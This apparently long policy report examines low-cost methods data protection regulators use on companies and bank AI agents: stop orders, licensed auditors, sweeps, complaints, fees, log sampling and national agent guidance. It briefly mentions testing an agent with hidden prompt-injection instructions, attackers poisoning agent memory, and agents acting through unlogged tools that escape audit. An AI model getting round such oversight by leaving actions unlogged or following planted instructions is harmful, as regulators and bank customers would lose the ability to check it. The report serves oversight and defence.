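Fines and stop orders differ most in who gains from delay. A company that appeals a fine usually keeps the money while the courts decide, as the large technology companies have done in Ireland. If a stop order stays in force during the appeal, the company loses business every day and has a reason to settle the matter quickly. In Brazil, World kept appealing for months while its paid scanning was suspended.

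A stop order also avoids the limits on fines. Kenya's maximum fine of about $41,000 is roughly what World handed out in tokens to 900 people, and World signed up more than 300,000 in the country. The turnover limit might have reduced the fine further, because the German company had told the ODPC that it had no revenue.

However, a stop order applies only to future conduct. The people whose irises World scanned got no compensation from these orders, and World kept whatever it had gained from growing quickly. A company that expects only a stop order may as well launch and operate until the order comes, which in Colombia took 16 months. Deterring this requires a fine as well, or an authority that can act within weeks.

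Mistaken orders to stop also do more damage than mistaken fines, because a court can order a fine refunded but can't give a company back the months it was closed. World argued in Thailand that the suspension could hurt "millions of users" who rely on its credential to protect against fraud. The claim is self-serving, but a bank could more justifiably say something similar about its customers. Regulators can limit the damage by banning only part of a company's activity, as Brazil's ANPD did when it banned only World's payments to users.

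Nor do stop orders enforce themselves: Nigeria's NDPC gave up its orders to Meta along with the fine.

### Would it work on a bank's agent?

One explanation for the difference between World and Meta in Nigeria is that World's scanning, unlike data transfers between Meta's servers, was visible, local and easy to halt. An inspector can see an Orb in a shopping mall, the people running it live in the country, and the company can cancel the next day's bookings.

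World's record in Kenya partly supports this. The scanning stopped in August 2023, but IAPP's *Parliament orders halt on Worldcoin's Kenya services* notes that World's virtual services were still available to Kenyans after the suspension. The deletion was the least visible part, took the longest, and remains the hardest to confirm. Comparing parts of one case avoids the many other differences between companies and countries.

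But visible local activity doesn't fully explain why companies obey. In September 2022 World resumed scanning with the same Orbs in defiance of the ODPC, and it did not stop until other parts of government stepped in. Meta obeyed Brazil's order even though AI training is neither visible nor local. However, Meta had announced the training in a public policy, and it wanted something that the ANPD could delay. A company seems to obey when the authority can detect disobedience and impose serious consequences for it, and visible local activity is one way to meet both conditions.

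A bank's internal agent does better on this test than one might expect. The bank is local even if the model runs abroad, and the agent is technically easy to halt because an administrator needs only a few minutes to withdraw its permission to amend accounts. Stopping it gets harder once the bank has dismissed the clerks who used to do the work, so an authority that might need to stop an agent should ask early how the bank would manage without it.

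Orders to stop are harder to apply to enterprise agents mainly because outsiders can't see what the agents do. World's iris scanning drew a crowd in Nairobi, and the ODPC still missed it until the news got out. If a bank's agent could read too many files, the authority would have to learn about it from a complaint, an employee or an inspection. After issuing the order, it would need the agent's permission settings and action log to check compliance, and it would have to check again after the next software update.

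## Cheap methods of supervision that have been tried

Checking an agent's settings and log takes skilled staff, and authorities that can't afford enough of them have looked for other ways to do the work. Nigeria licenses private auditors, Kenya relies on complainants, and European authorities share questionnaires, experts and software. They set up these schemes for ordinary data processing, and each would need changes to cover a bank's agent.

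### Nigeria's private auditors

Nigeria's NDPC, which gave up its fine against Meta, licenses private firms to audit the organisations it supervises. An NDPC official said it does this because it has limited manpower and resources to protect over 220 million people, according to ThisDay's *Data Protection* (2026). The NDPC's head told the firms, "We have given part of our power to you." The number of licensed firms had grown from 17 to 367 by November 2026.

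Every data controller and processor in Nigeria must carry out a yearly audit, but only those in the two highest tiers must file the result, according to Templars' *NDPC Issues the Nigeria Data Protection Act General Application and Implementation Directive* (2025). The top tier includes commercial banks, telecoms companies, insurers and any organisation that handles the data of more than 5,000 people in six months. The second includes government departments, universities and larger hospitals. Organisations in both tiers must file by 31 March through a licensed auditor, and the return covers governance, security, risk, data transfers abroad and outside processors.

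The filing fee runs from 100,000 to 1 million naira (very roughly $65 to $650), according to Templars' *Data Protection Compliance in Nigeria* (2026). An organisation that doesn't file risks a fine of 10 million naira or 2 per cent of its annual gross revenue, whichever is greater. The audit costs far more than the filing. Some auditors reportedly charge 10 million to 20 million naira, especially to multinationals, according to Nairametrics' *Nigeria targets N13.8 billion in data protection revenue for 2025* (2025).

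The scheme reaches many more organisations than the NDPC could inspect. Akintaro (2026), in *NDPC says Nigeria’s data protection industry now worth N16.2 billion*, reports more than 8,155 returns, compared with 246 investigations the NDPC had concluded. But these totals don't show how many returns revealed a breach or led to an investigation.

The NDPC also considers coverage low. In October 2026 its head said the year's 41,000 filings and registrations were less than 5 per cent of what he expected, according to EconoTimes' *NDPC Chief Says Compliance Filings Were Below 5% of Expected Level*. That implies he expected more than 820,000, but he didn't explain why. A filing rate for banks alone would be more useful, and the NDPC should be able to calculate it because it knows which banks exist.

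The quality of the audits is doubtful too. IAPP's *Nigeria's DPA rescinds operating licenses of data protection compliance organizations* reports that the NDPC's predecessor revoked 19 licences after finding that many auditors lacked "the requisite professionalism and capacity". The NDPC later raised the licence fee from 50,000 to 2 million naira to keep out firms that weren't serious (Leadership's *Data Protection Commission Invokes 19 DPCO Licences, Increases Fees To N2m*), but a firm can afford the fee without being serious. At the NDPC's training in November 2026, one of the trainers still saw "a lot of gaps in compliance audits", and an auditor admitted that there were many things her profession had not been doing well.

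The main objection is that the firms pay the auditors. An auditor who reports that a bank's agent has far too much access may lose the bank as a client, and perhaps its advisory work too. Templars is a law firm with an auditor's licence, and its note on the duty to file ends with an offer of the firm's services. Meta co-organised the November training, although social media companies are in the top tier and must file through these same auditors.

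Evidence from pollution control suggests that the conflict of interest is serious and that regulators can reduce it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. Those auditors systematically reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true level was usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had some of their readings repeated. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their emissions.

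The NDPC could copy this by collecting the audit fee with the filing fee, assigning the auditor, and redoing a few audits. Its head has threatened to revoke the licences of auditors who file false reports, but that threat means little unless somebody checks the reports. Redoing one audit per auditor would mean 367 audits, more than all the investigations the NDPC had concluded by February 2026. Redoing one for every fifth auditor would mean about 73, which seems more realistic.

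For the bank's agent, the auditor would check which tools and files the agent can reach, which actions need human approval, and which companies receive customers' data. In 2024 the NDPC fined Fidelity Bank 555.8 million naira, partly for using outside data processors that broke the rules. A second auditor can repeat the first one's work only if the bank has kept the agent's settings and log from the day of the first audit, whereas an engineer can measure a chimney again the next week.

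### Asking by letter

In August 2025 the NDPC tried a cheaper method, sending compliance notices to 1,368 organisations and giving each 21 days to answer. *Nigeria Targets 1,368 Firms in Landmark Data Protection Crackdown* (Aya, 2025) lists the recipients as 795 financial institutions, 392 insurance brokers, 136 gaming companies, 35 insurers and 10 pension firms.

The NDPC asked the organisation for the name of its data protection officer, a summary of its security measures, and proof that it had registered and filed its 2024 audit return (Jones Day's *Nigeria Launches Investigations Into Noncompliance With Nigeria Data Protection Act 2023* (2025)). The NDPC should already have had the registration and the audit return on file.

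The NDPC said early in 2026 that it had served notices on 1,348 organisations and would take further action against defaulters, according to BusinessDay. It doesn't seem to have published how many answered or what happened to the others, so outsiders can't tell whether the notices worked.

A bank could send all four items in an afternoon even while its agent had access to every loan file. The notices do little about this common problem with paper compliance, but they are useful for choosing whom to inspect. A firm that ignores a legal notice, or can't name its data protection officer, has probably neglected other things, and the authority needs no technical skill to prove that an answer is missing.

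### Europe's sweep on the right to erasure

European data protection authorities send similar letters, but they coordinate them through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). Each year the EDPB picks one topic, the authorities agree on a questionnaire, and each authority decides whom to send it to. The 2025 topic was the right to have one's data deleted. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) reports the results, with unusually full figures for an exercise of this kind.

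Thirty-two authorities took part. They contacted 7,943 controllers and received 764 replies, or just under 10 per cent. That average hides a sharp split:

| Approach | Response |
| --- | --- |
| Four of the five authorities that contacted the most controllers | Between 0.6 and 14 per cent replied |
| Other authorities gathering facts without a formal investigation | At least 60 per cent replied |
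| Nine authorities conducting formal investigations, mostly of three to nine organisations each | No gap between those contacted and those replying |

Writing to thousands of organisations without requiring a reply was close to useless as a measurement. The EDPB suggests several reasons why organisations did not reply, including a lack of resources, out-of-date contact details, the summer holidays and fear of an investigation. If controllers with weak procedures were the least likely to reply, the results overstate how good controllers' procedures are overall.

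Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance "average", and a few rated it "high". These ratings are weak evidence, because only some authorities asked for internal documents to back up the answers, and a few let controllers answer anonymously. More than half of the private companies that replied were large, and larger organisations tend to have better procedures.

The sweep was better at showing what goes wrong. Seventeen authorities were concerned about controllers whose procedures for deletion requests were missing, incomplete or out of date. One controller thought data in emails didn't count. Many left out backups without giving a reason, and some closed customers' accounts but kept their data in internal systems. A bank could easily make the same mistakes with its agent, whose memory and logs hold further copies of customer data at several companies.

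It is less clear whether the sweep changed anything. In the 2024 sweep, on people's right to see their data, many authorities had also found that controllers lacked procedures. This suggests that publishing recommendations doesn't fix the problem quickly, though it doesn't prove failure, because the two sweeps covered different rights and different controllers. Two authorities were considering formal investigations as a result of the 2025 sweep, and some German ones were considering action against controllers who hadn't answered. The 2026 sweep moves on to what companies tell people about the use of their data, according to Matheson's *EDPB Publishes CEF Report on the Right to Erasure*.

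This method appeals to small authorities because others share the work of writing the questions. An authority still has to read the answers, so it would do better to require answers from a hundred randomly chosen firms than to invite them from thousands.

A sweep on agents should ask for files more than descriptions. A bank can write that it "applies appropriate access controls" whether or not it does, but an export of the agent's permission settings is much harder to misrepresent. Coordination across countries would also be especially useful for agents, because many banks buy the same one. If twenty banks in ten countries all give it access to medical details, the vendor's default setting is probably the cause, and the vendor could fix all twenty with one change.

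### Letting complainants find the breaches

Kenya's compensation orders rely on the public to detect breaches. The complainant supplies the first evidence free of charge, and the firm pays compensation for the harm. The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC) bears the cost of staff time and of defending its orders in court.

However, people can complain only about what they notice, and many don't complain even then. The erasure sweep offers some evidence of this, since most of the controllers that replied had received no deletion requests in two years. Customers were fairly willing to make them, but job applicants, employees and people applying for public services seldom did, perhaps because they didn't want to annoy an organisation they depend on. A recruitment agent could therefore treat applicants badly for a long time without prompting many complaints.

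A single complaint about an AI agent can reveal much more than one person's case. If a bank's agent sends a hospital bill to the wrong customer, the cause may be a setting that affects every customer, whereas if a clerk did it, the investigator would learn only about that clerk's mistake. The investigator can also search the agent's log for other messages that went wrong in the same way. An authority that closes the case once the bank has apologised loses the chance to find them.

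Complaints only help if staff get to the important ones in time, and the surge of AI-written complaints in Ireland makes that harder. Software could sort complaints by subject, urgency and the company involved. So far, authorities seem to have mainly automated their first contact with the public. Spain's AEPD has a chatbot that offers people forms for exercising their rights, and Greece's authority has an online assistant for the same purpose. There is little public evidence on how well software ranks complaints.

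Ranking could place a serious but clumsily written complaint below a trivial one that an AI has written in perfect legal prose. Grouping complaints seems safer and, for overseeing agents, more useful. Five complaints about misdirected mail from the same bank look minor when five officials each read one, but together they point to a fault in the bank's agent. Sorting saves less time in Europe, where authorities must handle every complaint. The authority would also have to prevent complaints from leaking through its AI vendor.

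### Making firms pay for supervision

Registration fees give an authority money that doesn't depend on winning cases. Kenya's ODPC earns far more from them than from fines. In Nigeria, fees and sanctions had brought the federal government over 5.2 billion naira (roughly $3.5 million) by February 2026. A later Vanguard report put the sum at 7.2 billion. Both sources describe the money as public revenue, so it is unclear how much the NDPC can spend on inspectors.

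The NDPC also says that data protection has become a 16.2 billion naira industry. Its head had earlier explained that such estimates add up what auditors and others in the compliance business earn, so much of the 16.2 billion is money that firms spend on compliance. The auditing scheme saves the NDPC money by moving the cost to firms, but it may not be cheap for the country as a whole.

An authority funded by fees may pursue unpaid certificate fees before dangerous practices. Defenders of this model can answer that fees are still better than fines, because an authority that kept its fines would profit from finding firms guilty, and courts would be right to be suspicious of it.

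A fee could also directly fund the supervision of agents. If Kenya charged its current fee of 25,000 shillings for each agent that can move money or amend customers' records, a thousand such agents would bring in 25 million shillings, more than half of what the ODPC spent on compliance and inspection, excluding salaries, in the year to June 2025. But firms would have a reason to hide agents, or to merge ten of them into one with very broad permissions, which is worse for security. A flat fee per firm, with free registration of each agent, would avoid this.

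### Borrowed experts and free software

Most small authorities can't employ a specialist in AI security, but they could share one. The EDPB runs a Support Pool of Experts, which hires outsiders to write reports and training courses and build tools that all European authorities can use. In 2025 it published the results of seven projects and started nine more. One is a guide to privacy risks in large language models, whose worked examples include a chatbot for customer queries and an assistant that manages travel and schedules. The EDPB also held a training camp on auditing AI for 50 people from 24 countries, according to its annual report.

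The pool's most practical product is probably the website auditing tool, which helps an inspector record and assess whether a site complies with the law as she visits it. The 2025 version added a server on which colleagues can share audits, and a seven-minute video explains how to use it. The server software is free and open source, so an authority in Nairobi could run it too.

The tool examines only what a website sends to its visitors, so it would miss most of what a bank's agent does. An inspector could still test the agent from outside by opening a customer account, with the bank's agreement or a legal power to do so, and sending the agent a message with hidden instructions. Checking the agent's internal actions would take a different tool, one that reads action logs and picks out, for example, every message that contained medical details. Once someone has written that tool, every authority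 can use it, provided that banks keep their logs in a similar format.

Publication is also slow. An expert finished the pool's report on supervising complex algorithms in March 2024, and the EDPB published it in January 2025. Ten months is a long time when vendors change their agents every few weeks. The EDPB seems aware of the problem and has begun moving two of its AI training courses to a public site where outsiders can propose corrections.

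Shared experts also cannot replace an authority's own staff, because somebody local has to decide which bank to inspect, understand what the tool found and defend the finding in court.

### What the bank would have to record

None of these methods would get far with the bank's agent on the records that most data protection laws now require. Four additions would help most of them:

| Record | What the bank would put in it | Who would use it |
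| --- | --- | --- |
| Register of agents | Each agent's vendor, model provider, tools, permissions and the person who can switch it off | The authority, to choose whom to inspect, and the authorities running a sweep |
| Standard action log | The time of each action, the data and tools involved, and who or what authorised it | Auditors, investigators following up a complaint, and shared software |
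| Sample of logged actions | A few hundred entries that the auditor or the authority picks at random | Auditors, and inspectors who check their work |
| Incident form | What the agent did wrong, how many people it affected, and which version was running | The authority, to match incidents at different banks |

The register would be the cheapest, because the authority already has a form and a fee for registering companies. It would go out of date quickly unless banks had to update their entries whenever an agent gained a new tool. An incident form depends on banks reporting honestly, and a bank that expects a fine for every form will send very few. An authority could treat banks more lightly if they report a fault early, which a regulator that starts with persuasion would do anyway.

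### How many logged actions to check

The bank's agent might take 100,000 actions a month, and no inspector can read them all. Suppose that 1 per cent of them contain a certain fault, such as sending a customer's medical details to a tool that doesn't need them. If the inspector picks one action at random, the chance of missing the fault is 0.99. If she picks *n* actions, the chance of missing it every time is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once, she needs

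*0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1*

So she must check 299 actions, or about 300. Surprisingly, the answer barely depends on the size of the log. It would be about 300 for a million actions as well, so a large bank is no harder to sample than a medium-sized one. The frequency of the fault matters far more:

| Share of actions with the fault | Actions to check for a 95% chance of seeing one | Time at two minutes each |
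| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 59 | 2 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 10 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1,000 hours |

Sampling is therefore a cheap way to find common faults, but it is very unlikely to find rare ones. A fault in one of every 10,000 actions would still affect ten customers a month at this bank, and a complaint or a software search of the whole log is more likely to reveal it.

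If the inspector recognises the fault only half the time she sees it, she needs to check 598 actions instead of 299. She also has to draw the sample herself, at random, because a bank that chooses which actions to send can leave out the faulty ones.

She can save a lot of work by sampling only the risky actions. Suppose refunds make up 5 per cent of the log and 1 per cent of refunds go to the wrong account, so that one action in 2,000 is a faulty refund. She would have to read almost 6,000 entries from the whole log to have the same chance of finding one as she would from reading 299 refunds.

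The same calculation can be used to check complaints that software has ranked as unimportant. An official who reads 299 of them, chosen at random, and finds no serious one can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all the complaints ranked as unimportant are serious.

All of this assumes the log is complete. Suppose 1,000 of the month's 100,000 actions are faulty, but 800 of those never reach the log, perhaps because the agent makes them through a tool that doesn't record its calls. The log then holds 99,200 entries, of which 200, or about 0.2 per cent, are faulty. A sample of 299 has only a 45 per cent chance of including a faulty entry. If all 1,000 are missing, the inspector could read the entire log without finding a fault, and she would probably conclude that the agent was working well.

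She has to test the log against records that the agent doesn't write, because a bigger sample can't solve this. She could pick 299 refunds at random from the bank's payment ledger and look for each in the log. If all 299 are there, she can be 95 per cent confident that the log omits fewer than 1 per cent of refunds. She could do the same with the mail server's list of sent messages. Numbering the log's entries in sequence would also expose deletions, though not actions that the agent never logged. None of these checks covers what a model provider abroad keeps.

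## What regulators have said and done about agents so far

Since late 2025, at least seven public bodies have published documents about AI agents, and Ireland's authority has negotiated with companies that make them. Publishing advice and negotiating commitments both cost much less than a formal investigation, so they could suit an authority with few staff. Their effects are harder to judge, because neither an authority's advice nor a company's promise shows what the company does.

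### Advice on roles, memory, access and approval

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, covered agents early, in its yearly forecast of technology trends. The chapter on agents in *TechSonar Report 2025-2026* (2025) describes risks without setting rules. The ICO called its January 2026 report "early thoughts" and, according to the law blog Inside Privacy, explicitly did not intend it as guidance. In February, Spain's AEPD gave much more detail on how to comply.

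On 16 March 2026, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner, the PCPD (2026), issued a short alert after public discussion of the security risks of OpenClaw, an agent that people can run on their own computers. In August the PCPD (2026) published fuller guidance with a security checklist.

| Document | Who is responsible | Agent memory | Access rights | Human approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EDPS, November 2025 | Hard to settle between developer, deployer and user | Persists after the task and makes erasure very difficult | Warns of blanket access to people's devices | No rule |
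| UK, January 2026 | Organisations, though roles in the supply chain are hard to assign | Warns that attackers may plant false data in it | Let users choose which tools and databases the agent can reach | Consider it before the agent opens personal data |
| Spain, February 2026 | Depends on what each outside service does with the data | Divide it up, clean it, set strict time limits or switch it off | Access policies and lists of approved services | For tools that could have a greater impact |
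| Hong Kong, March 2026 | Not covered | Not covered | The minimum for the task, and no administrator rights | Consider it for decisions with a significant impact |
| Hong Kong, August 2026 | The organisation using the agent | Set maximum retention periods and review long-term memory | As in March, with separate limits for each purpose | Adopt it for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions |

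The advice from Hong Kong's PCPD became firmer between its two documents. In March it told users to "consider" keeping a human in control of significant decisions. In August it told organisations to do so, and its examples of such decisions included permanently deleting personal data and approving its transmission to a third party. It also recommended an action log that records each operation, its time, the tools and data involved, and the agent's reasoning.

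The authorities agree most on access rights, which are also the easiest of the four subjects for an inspector to check. The AEPD gives the example of an agent that needs to know whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. The agent could ask the organiser about that one person instead of downloading the whole list. Similarly, a bank could let its agent ask the payment system whether a shop charged the customer's card twice, without giving the agent her payment history.

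The EDPS and the AEPD agree less on agents' memory. The EDPS expects people to find it very difficult to have their data corrected or erased once an agent has combined it and stored it in memory. The AEPD holds that using an agent should not reduce people's rights, and that the memory must make it technically possible to exercise them. If the EDPS is right about the products on the market, the AEPD's position implies that many companies shouldn't use those products for personal data, at least with long-term memory switched on.

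Detailed action logs make this harder. The AEPD notes that logs also hold personal data, including data about the employees who instruct the agent. A bank that followed the PCPD's advice on logging could still have a copy in its logs of everything it had erased from the agent's memory. It could avoid most of that by logging a reference to the customer's record instead of its contents, but an inspector would then need the original record to understand the log.

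The ICO and the PCPD also differ in emphasis on accuracy. The PCPD suggests reducing errors with chain of thought, in which the model works through a problem in intermediate steps. The ICO accepts that this can help but warns that the model may still make things up, according to Inside Privacy. A bank would be safer using ordinary software to check a name and account number against its customer database.

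### How much human approval would cost

Suppose again that the bank's agent takes 100,000 actions a month, 5 per cent of them refunds, and that a clerk needs two minutes to check each action. Approving every refund would take about 167 hours a month, or roughly one full-time employee, while approving every action would take about 3,333 hours, or about 20 employees. The bank would then have little reason to use an agent.

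The bank therefore needs to know which actions the advice covers. Read literally, the PCPD's example of transmitting personal data to third parties could include every query to the card network. The bank would probably argue that the advice applies only where a decision may significantly affect someone. The PCPD hasn't given a threshold, and a small authority that copied its wording would face the same dispute.

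Approval can also become a formality. The threats the AEPD lists include "automation bias", people's tendency to accept what a machine proposes, and shifting all responsibility to the human supervisor. It also recommends making agents' actions reversible where possible. The ICO doubts that companies can always leave control to the people using the agent, and suggests that suppliers may have to build in more controls before deployment. A clerk who approves 240 refunds in a working day may soon stop reading them. An authority could test for this by asking how many refunds the clerk rejected last month, or by having the bank insert a few obviously wrong ones.

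Jose Belarmino, the Philippines' deputy privacy commissioner, spoke on a panel about how hard it is to define "meaningful" human intervention, as Koek and Curatella report in *FPF at the Singapore Data Festival 2026*. He argued that human intervention should begin when a company first decides to adopt an AI system. An authority could check whether it did with little effort by asking who approved the purchase and what they knew about the agent's permissions.

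### Who else has published advice

Türkiye's authority published guidance on agentic AI on 12 March 2026, according to Egemenoglu's *Approaches Of Turkish And International Authorities To Agentic AI* (2026). The guidance's most distinctive point is that a company may have to keep reassessing its legal basis as an agent moves between steps. The Dutch authority and Singapore's IMDA, whose framework for agents is voluntary, have also published documents specifically on agents, according to the law firm Bird & Bird.

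Neither Egemenoglu nor Bird & Bird lists an African or Latin American authority. That is weak evidence that none has published anything, because Bird & Bird's list for the past year also leaves out Türkiye. Officials from two small jurisdictions spoke at the Singapore panel. Luxembourg's commissioner, Alain Herrmann, acknowledged that companies may find it hard to map everything an agent does with personal data. Lori Baker, of Dubai's international financial centre, said her office aims to build human oversight into every level of an agent's deployment by trying out internal policies. A company could not treat these conference remarks as official advice.

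A small authority can adapt existing guidance instead of writing its own. The PCPD lets anyone share and adapt its text if they give credit, and it based its own checklist on a standard that a mainland Chinese committee had published a month earlier. An authority could probably publish a local version within weeks, spending most of that time matching the advice to its own law.

At a closed meeting in Singapore, Asia-Pacific regulators warned against rigid checklists, which may seem to make compliance easy but work poorly when technology changes. They preferred controlled trials of new products and consultation before launch. Those methods require skilled staff, but an inspector with little training can check whether an agent has administrator rights. A short checklist with a yearly review therefore seems a reasonable starting point for a small authority.

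Advice about agents also dates quickly, although the risks the EDPS described in November 2025 have held up better than its forecast. The EDPS wrote then that nobody had yet successfully implemented agentic systems that independently manage complex business processes, and that most practical uses involved single agents under close human supervision. Four months later, the PCPD was warning the public about agents that handle email and payments without a user's real-time involvement.

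Most of these documents create no new duties. The PCPD says its guidance is for general reference only, but the law it explains is binding. Advice can still help in a later case, because a bank that read the advice and then gave its agent administrator rights would struggle to claim that it didn't know the risk.

### Hong Kong's checks on companies

The PCPD has also looked at how organisations use AI in general. Between January and May 2026, it checked 60 organisations in sectors from banking to property management. *The Privacy Commissioner’s Office has Completed Compliance Checks on 60 Organisations* (2026) reports that 57 of them used AI, that 24 used it on personal data, and that the PCPD found no breach of the law.

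The result provides little evidence about agents. The systems the PCPD describes include chatbots, text recognition and data analysis tools, and it mentions agents only in its closing advice. The sample also leans towards organisations with the means to comply, since half had more than 500 employees.

The finding is weaker than it sounds, even for AI in general. Even if the 24 organisations had been a random sample and the PCPD had been certain to spot any breach, finding none would have been consistent with up to about 12 per cent of such organisations breaking the law.

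All 24 organisations gave people a notice about how they would use their data, but only seven mentioned AI tools in it. Bird & Bird calls this omission a known gap in the market. The PCPD did not treat the other 17 as breaking the law, but in August it advised organisations that complying with the rules on such notices means being transparent about using agents. Repeating the checks only on organisations that use agents would show whether the August advice had any effect.

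Fifteen of the 24 companies had referred to the PCPD's advice on AI, and all of those that had used its main AI framework kept a human in control of decisions. The guidance may have changed their conduct, but careful companies are also more likely to read guidance. Comparing the same companies before and after publication would give better evidence.

### Ireland's commitments on private messages

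On 4 December 2026 the DPC (2026) announced that several global technology companies had committed not to train AI models on people's private messages, after the DPC told them that this would violate the GDPR. The companies had planned to use data extracted from email and direct-message services through agents and other personalised tools.

The DPC was particularly concerned about people who had never agreed to the use of their data. A man who connects an agent to his inbox gives it access to the emails his friends, doctor and colleagues have sent him, and they probably don't know that he uses an agent. A setting that lets him opt out of training doesn't protect them if he leaves training on.

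Several companies also made commitments about "special category" data, such as health information, and talks on that and other issues continue. The DPC did not name the companies or announce any fine or order. It said it would work to ensure that the companies keep their commitments and would take further action where necessary.

On paper, this is a better result than Brazil's ANPD obtained from Meta, because nobody has to opt out. But the ANPD's case concerned public posts, which companies can more easily argue are fair to use, and the ANPD had to act after Meta's new policy took effect. The Irish talks took place before the planned training began, when the companies had less to lose by agreeing. This timing matters a great deal because it is hard to remove a person's messages from a trained model.

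It is unclear how much the commitments help the bank's customer. The DPC did not say whether a message to a company's customer-service mailbox counts as a private communication, or whether the commitments cover people outside Europe. "Training" could also mean several things. A vendor might stop feeding messages to its main model and still use them to test a new version or train a smaller model that filters spam. The bank's own contract may protect its customers better, as long as it explicitly bars these uses.

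### How Ireland's supervision works

The Irish talks resemble a method that the DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes. One DPC unit deals with large technology companies outside formal inquiries. Companies can voluntarily bring the unit a product before they start processing people's data. They supply briefings, risk assessments and compliance documents, and the unit recommends changes to address serious risks before the product reaches the European market.

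Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, counts around 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025, an average of about 36 a year. She reports that 72 per cent of the unit's "decisions" involved transparency, though these were probably recommendations, since that is what the DPC's own charts count. Some companies thought they had good reasons to say little, for example that criminals who knew about a fraud detection system might evade it. The DPC insisted that companies must inform people before processing their data and cannot make up for it later.

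These figures measure how much work the unit did. They don't show how many recommendations companies followed, or what the products would have looked like without them. The DPC says it has secured significant improvements in compliance, but it has an obvious interest in saying so. A table showing which recommendations companies accepted, rejected or later dropped would be much more informative and wouldn't need to reveal any trade secrets.

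The method needn't take many people. If one official spent four weeks on each product, 36 products a year would occupy about three full-time staff. This is only an illustration, and a complicated agent could take far longer. Still, an authority the size of Kenya's could probably staff this work, provided it can hire people who understand the documents.

### For and against bargaining in private

The best argument for private talks is speed. The DPC obtained its commitments within weeks, while Nigeria's NDPC spent 17 months investigating Meta and then dropped its orders. Companies will also show a regulator unfinished plans that they would never publish, and changing a plan costs them much less than withdrawing a product. Ireland has had trouble collecting its large fines, so it has particular reason to prefer an agreement that nobody appeals.

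The main argument against this approach is that outsiders can't check the result. Users don't know which companies made the promises, so they can't choose those companies or complain when one breaks a promise. Employees who see a breach may not know that their company promised anything. Other vendors learn only the general rule, and no court reviews whether the DPC interpreted the law correctly.

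A promise may also be harder to enforce than an order. If a company broke its promise, the DPC would probably still have to open a case and prove a breach of the GDPR, and the training might be finished by then. Regular private contact could also make officials reluctant to punish a product they had helped design. Ireland's record on this is mixed, since the DPC imposed its large fine on TikTok while running the voluntary supervision.

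Secrecy is easier to defend before a launch than after it, because competitors can see a product once it is on sale. At that point the authority could publish the company's name, the exact commitment and the date it took effect. Some companies might then avoid voluntary talks, but many would still want to know about a legal problem before spending money on a launch, so the drop in participation would probably be tolerable.

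Publication would also give outsiders a crude way to test the promise. A researcher could open test accounts, fill them with unique invented sentences and connect an agent. If a later model reproduced those sentences, that would suggest the company had broken its promise. If it didn't, that would prove little, because models don't retain most text that appears only once in their training data. A reliable check would need the company's records of its training data, which the DPC is well placed to demand.

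### Whether a small authority could get the same promises

Ireland's regulator has unusual leverage in negotiations because it is the lead authority for these companies across the 30 countries of the European Economic Area. A company that ignores it risks trouble in one of the world's richest markets. An authority elsewhere can usually threaten a launch only in its own country, and a vendor might delay that launch or leave the country out.

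Kenya's experience with World shows the risk of relying on letters alone. The ODPC told the company in May 2023 to stop collecting sensitive data, but scanning stopped only that August, after other parts of the government intervened.

However, the Irish announcement makes the request easier. A small authority could write to each large vendor and ask whether it has stopped using private messages for training, and whether that applies in the authority's country. A vendor that has already built the exclusion for Europe could extend it with little technical work, although it would lose that training data. Many vendors might not answer. The authority could publish the answers along with the names of vendors that didn't reply, and a bank choosing between two agents would have a reason to consider this information.

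The authority would have more influence over the vendor through the bank. As the controller, the bank needs a contract with the vendor, and the authority can insist that the contract bar training on customers' messages. A vendor that refused would lose the bank's business, which would hurt it more than a letter from the regulator. If the country's ten largest banks all asked for the same clause, even a large vendor might agree. This wouldn't protect people who connect an agent to their personal inbox, because they deal with the vendor directly rather than through a local company.

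### Fines and orders over agents

It is unclear whether any data protection authority has fined a company, or ordered it to stop processing data, over an AI agent's actions. The DPC announced no such sanction in December, and the PCPD's checks ended without one. Italy's fine over ChatGPT concerned a chatbot rather than an agent, and a court later cancelled it.

Such cases would be hard to count even if they existed. If a bank's agent sent a hospital bill to a stranger, the authority would probably record a security failure and might never mention the agent. A news report of a fine is also poor evidence without the authority's own decision, which should name the company and explain what the agent did wrong. Headlines about Nigeria's settlement with Meta, for example, differed greatly from the documents.

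A lack of sanctions by December 2026 wouldn't show that companies are complying. If an authority opened a case when the PCPD issued its March alert and worked as fast as the NDPC did in its case against Meta, it would finish in August 2027. Appeals could then take years.

Breaches involving agents are also harder to notice than many ordinary ones, because nobody tells the customer when, for example, a bank's agent reads a file it doesn't need. The PCPD dealt with breaches that were easier to notice on the day it published its guidance on agents, when it announced warning letters to three domestic helpers who had given their employers' contact details to lenders. According to the PCPD's *Privacy Commissioner’s Office (1) Follows up on Three Cases* (2026), the employers found out when the lenders contacted them about unpaid debts, and the helpers admitted what they had done.

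A small authority would do well to choose a first case it can prove from documents, such as one against a bank that gave its agent access to every account without writing an impact assessment, or that has no contract with the company running the model. Such a case wouldn't settle who is responsible when an agent picks its own tools, but the authority could finish it with the staff it has.

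## Studies of copied laws and imported standards

A government with few legal drafters and technical staff can borrow existing rules instead of writing its own. Many countries have done this with the GDPR, and they can now do the same with foreign AI laws, frameworks and technical standards.

### The case for borrowing

The strongest case for following Europe comes from Anu Bradford of Columbia University, who coined the term "Brussels effect". Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, points out that EU rules are precise, detailed and available in many languages, so countries with less-skilled agencies and courts can copy them fairly easily. These countries can in effect rely on a richer and more experienced regulator for part of the work. They can also learn of problems from European investigations, which makes their own enforcement cheaper. The Philippine and Thai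 authorities did something similar when they cited other countries' actions against World.

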